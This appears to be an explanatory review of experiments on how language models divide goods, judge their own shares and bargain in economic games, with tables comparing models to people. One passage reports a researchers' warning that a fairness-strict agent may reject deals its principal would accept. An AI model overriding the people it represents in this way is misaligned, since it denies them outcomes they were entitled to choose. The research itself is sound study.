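| | Equitable | No envy | Maximin | Efficient | Greatest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 44% | 34% | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 41% | 33% | 69% | 24% |
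| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 51% | 24% | 54% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 26% | 14% | 71% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 39% | 14% | 40% | 17% |

We cannot conclude from the first two columns that anyone ranks no-envy above equality. One of the problems has 28 envy-free divisions and only one that makes everyone equally well off, so even random answers would be envy-free more often. Comparing people with models is safer because both faced the same problems. The clearest difference is that people chose equitable divisions about four times as often as models did.

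One possible reason is the method the models often describe in their explanations, which is to give each item to whoever values it most. This tends to produce a large total utility and sometimes avoids envy, but it rarely equalizes utilities. The explanations also contain mistakes in comparing numbers and applying the definitions, so a model may not choose the division that equalizes utilities because it failed to find it.

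### Choosing from a menu

So Hosseini and Khanna also gave the models a short list of divisions and asked which was fairest. In one problem, two people share three items. The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| Option | First person's utility | Second person's utility | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 40 | No envy, with one item left over |
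| 2 | 35 | 35 | Equal utilities, with one item left over |
| 3 | 45 | 65 | The highest minimum |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | The greatest total |
| 5 | 65 | 25 | None of these |

GPT-4o chose option 2 in more than 60% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than 70%, although both people would be better off with option 1, 3 or 4. In another problem, a third of human respondents proposed the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. But when the same division appeared on a menu, GPT-4o and Claude picked it more than 80% of the time.

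The other two models, Llama and Gemini, did not change in this way, and chose the equal division in less than 2% of their answers across the menus. Hosseini and Khanna also tried two menus on which every option was unequal. On the first, GPT-4o picked the option with the smallest gap 89% of the time, while Gemini picked the one with the largest gap 93% of the time. On the second, which included money, these rates fell to 53% and 28%.

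GPT-4o and Claude seemed indifferent to equality when they proposed divisions themselves, but strongly committed to it when they chose from a menu. This is most likely because finding an equal division requires searching through many combinations, while recognizing one only requires comparing a few numbers. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share of equal divisions from 8% to 22% in the problem with money, but made no significant difference in another problem.

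### What the word "fair" does

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a much larger set of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 items. They asked the models for a "fair" division without defining the word. The divisions reached 92% to 94% of the greatest possible total utility but were far from meeting the EF1 test, which allows envy only if removing one item would end it.

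To measure how far the models' divisions fell short of EF1, Cookson and colleagues found the person with the strongest complaint and compared that person's bundle with the one they envied, minus one item. On average, the complainant's bundle was worth 36% as much under Claude's divisions, 35% under GPT-4o's and 17% under Gemini's. Spliddit's rule, which maximizes the product of utilities, always satisfies EF1 and still reached 86% of the greatest possible total utility. The models' divisions were therefore much less fair, and their total utility was only slightly larger.

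But these prompts told the models to return only the division, with no reasoning, which favours quick methods such as giving each item to the highest bidder. In the random problems, some people's numbers also added up to more than others', and the more these totals differed, the less fair the divisions became. The models did better on real disputes from Spliddit, where everyone's points add up to the same total. Changing the story from objects to heirlooms or company machines made little difference.

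Defining EF1 in the prompt helped, and for GPT-4o and Gemini it worked best when the prompt presented the task as a purely mathematical puzzle and never mentioned fairness. Cookson and colleagues infer that the word "fair" brings in other ideas that compete with the definition. Claude still favoured a high total in the puzzle version.

The word "fair" does have some effect by itself, however. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for the "most desirable" division, or simply for a division, all four models mostly chose the one with the greatest total utility. Telling a model that it cared about equality had little effect: GPT-4o equalized utilities in about 17% of its answers, and the other models did so less often.

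Details that should not matter also changed the answers. Asking for the division in a fixed computer-readable format changed the most common answer in three of the ten problems for GPT-4o and in seven for Claude. With that format, Gemini gave the same division 99 times out of 100 in one problem, but gave that division only seven times after Hosseini and Khanna reordered the items.

Assigning the model a role had mixed effects. In one problem, Claude's most common answer gave the second person 60 points when Claude was an outsider, but only 40 when Claude played that person. Gemini's most common answer gave the third person 52 points when Gemini was an outsider and 97 when it played that person. People's answers did not change significantly when they had a share at stake.

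### Judging one's own share

The models in these experiments all date from 2024 and acted as outside planners. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as recipients, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, and compared them with 150 people who answered the same questions. Each question describes four pirates sharing ten items and asks the respondent, as one of the pirates, about their own share.

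In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket that the pirate values at $73, which is more than a quarter of the total ($59). But if another pirate received the diamond, radio and stone bust, which the first pirate values at $101, the first would envy that share. Whether the division is fair therefore depends on the test used and on whether the pirate can see what the others received.

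People and models ranked the tests similarly, and both accepted envy-free divisions most often. But the models were stricter. People accepted divisions that met only a weakened test, such as EF1, about half the time, while the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did. The table shows how often people and two of these models accepted their shares when Han and colleagues varied the question.

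| | People | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They see only their own share | 80% | 33% | 33% |
| They see every share | 86% | 19% | 14% |
| "Do you find your share acceptable?" | 73% | 30% | 25% |
| "Would you like to keep it or swap?" (kept it) | 31% | 26% | 46% |

Three of the other models became more likely to accept a share after seeing everyone else's, so not all language models are strict in this way. When a swap would have benefited both sides, people made it less than half the time, while every model made it more than 80% of the time. Some people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

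Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models. When the prompt showed only the model's own share, the reasoning was usually about whether that share was worth a quarter of the total. When the question was about swapping, the reasoning was usually only about the model's own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When the question was whether the share was acceptable, and the prompt showed how the others valued the bundles, the reasoning was usually a check for envy. Another language model classified the reasoning, and written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but the pattern fits the changes in the answers.

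Han and colleagues warn that an agent that is strict about fairness may turn down a deal that the person it represents would have accepted. If two heirs with no money wanted the same house, an agent that insisted on no-envy would reject any plan that gave it to one of them.

The 2024 models maximized the total when proposing divisions for other people, while the 2026 models avoided envy when judging their own shares. The difference in task may explain the difference in results, so the results don't show that models moved from one idea of fairness to the other.

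### Bargaining over money

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including the ultimatum game. In that game, Anthropic's Claude models offered 40% to 50% of the money, while people offer 40% on average. In a game where both players simultaneously name the share they want, the Claude models asked for only 32% to 41%. OpenAI's newest models offered less and asked for more.

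The models differed most in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4% and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until the ninth of ten rounds and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

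These figures are less precise than they look because the most advanced models played each game only once against each opponent. Those models faced only simple programs with fixed strategies, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models behave alike because the company trains them on a written set of principles, but acknowledges that the data cannot show the cause.

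Instructions can also change how a model bargains. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models reject low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to maximize their own gain. In the dictator game, one player alone decides how to split the money. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models often favoured fair splits, but that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) significantly affected their choices. A company that builds a negotiating agent on one of these models can therefore make it more or less generous without retraining it.

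### From choices to principles

A language model that offers an even split in the ultimatum game may be aiming for equal payoffs or selfishly avoiding a refusal, as a person might. The offer may also come from its training data, since thousands of texts describe what people usually do in the experiment.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate memory from calculation by changing the payoffs of the ultimatum game. In his version, two players still share 100 points, but the responder gets 40 points for refusing. A responder who only wants points should therefore refuse an offer of 37 and accept one of 45. Only one of the 12 models set its threshold, the lowest offer it would accept, where the new payoffs required. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction,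 and three had no threshold in either version. Another model had a threshold only in the changed version, and put it where people put theirs in the ordinary game.

All 12 models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger ones might do better. But the experiment shows why refusals that look human are weak evidence of a concern for fairness, and even the model that passed showed only that it could follow the payoffs.

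A principle inferred from one kind of answer may also fail to predict another kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to estimate how much weight they gave to their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then used these weights to predict the models' choices in the last round of several games, where players have no future moves to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its weights predicted.

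Problems in which each test selects a different division, such as the menu with five options, reveal more about a model's idea of fairness than dividing cash does, because an equal split of cash passes every test. Researchers could attribute a principle to a model only if the same test predicted its answers across proposals, menus, roles and unfamiliar payoffs. GPT-4o does not meet this standard for equality, because it almost never proposed the equal division even though it almost always chose it from some menus.

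Agreement with people is a different standard, and a model can do well on it without following any principle. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, on the human answers about the pirates. Its agreement with people improved on some questions, but only because it learned to give the most common answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Before this training, Phi-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

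The human average is also a doubtful target. The people in the pirate study came mainly from the United States and Canada, often disagreed with one another, and accepted their shares 73% or 31% of the time depending on the question. People may not want a model to behave as they do. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), two experiments with 2,658 participants compared the standards people apply to humans and to models acting on their behalf. In the dictator game, participants judged eight of the 11 possible splits less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that favoured the model's own side. Many people would therefore think a model had acted wrongly if it kept as much money as the average person does.
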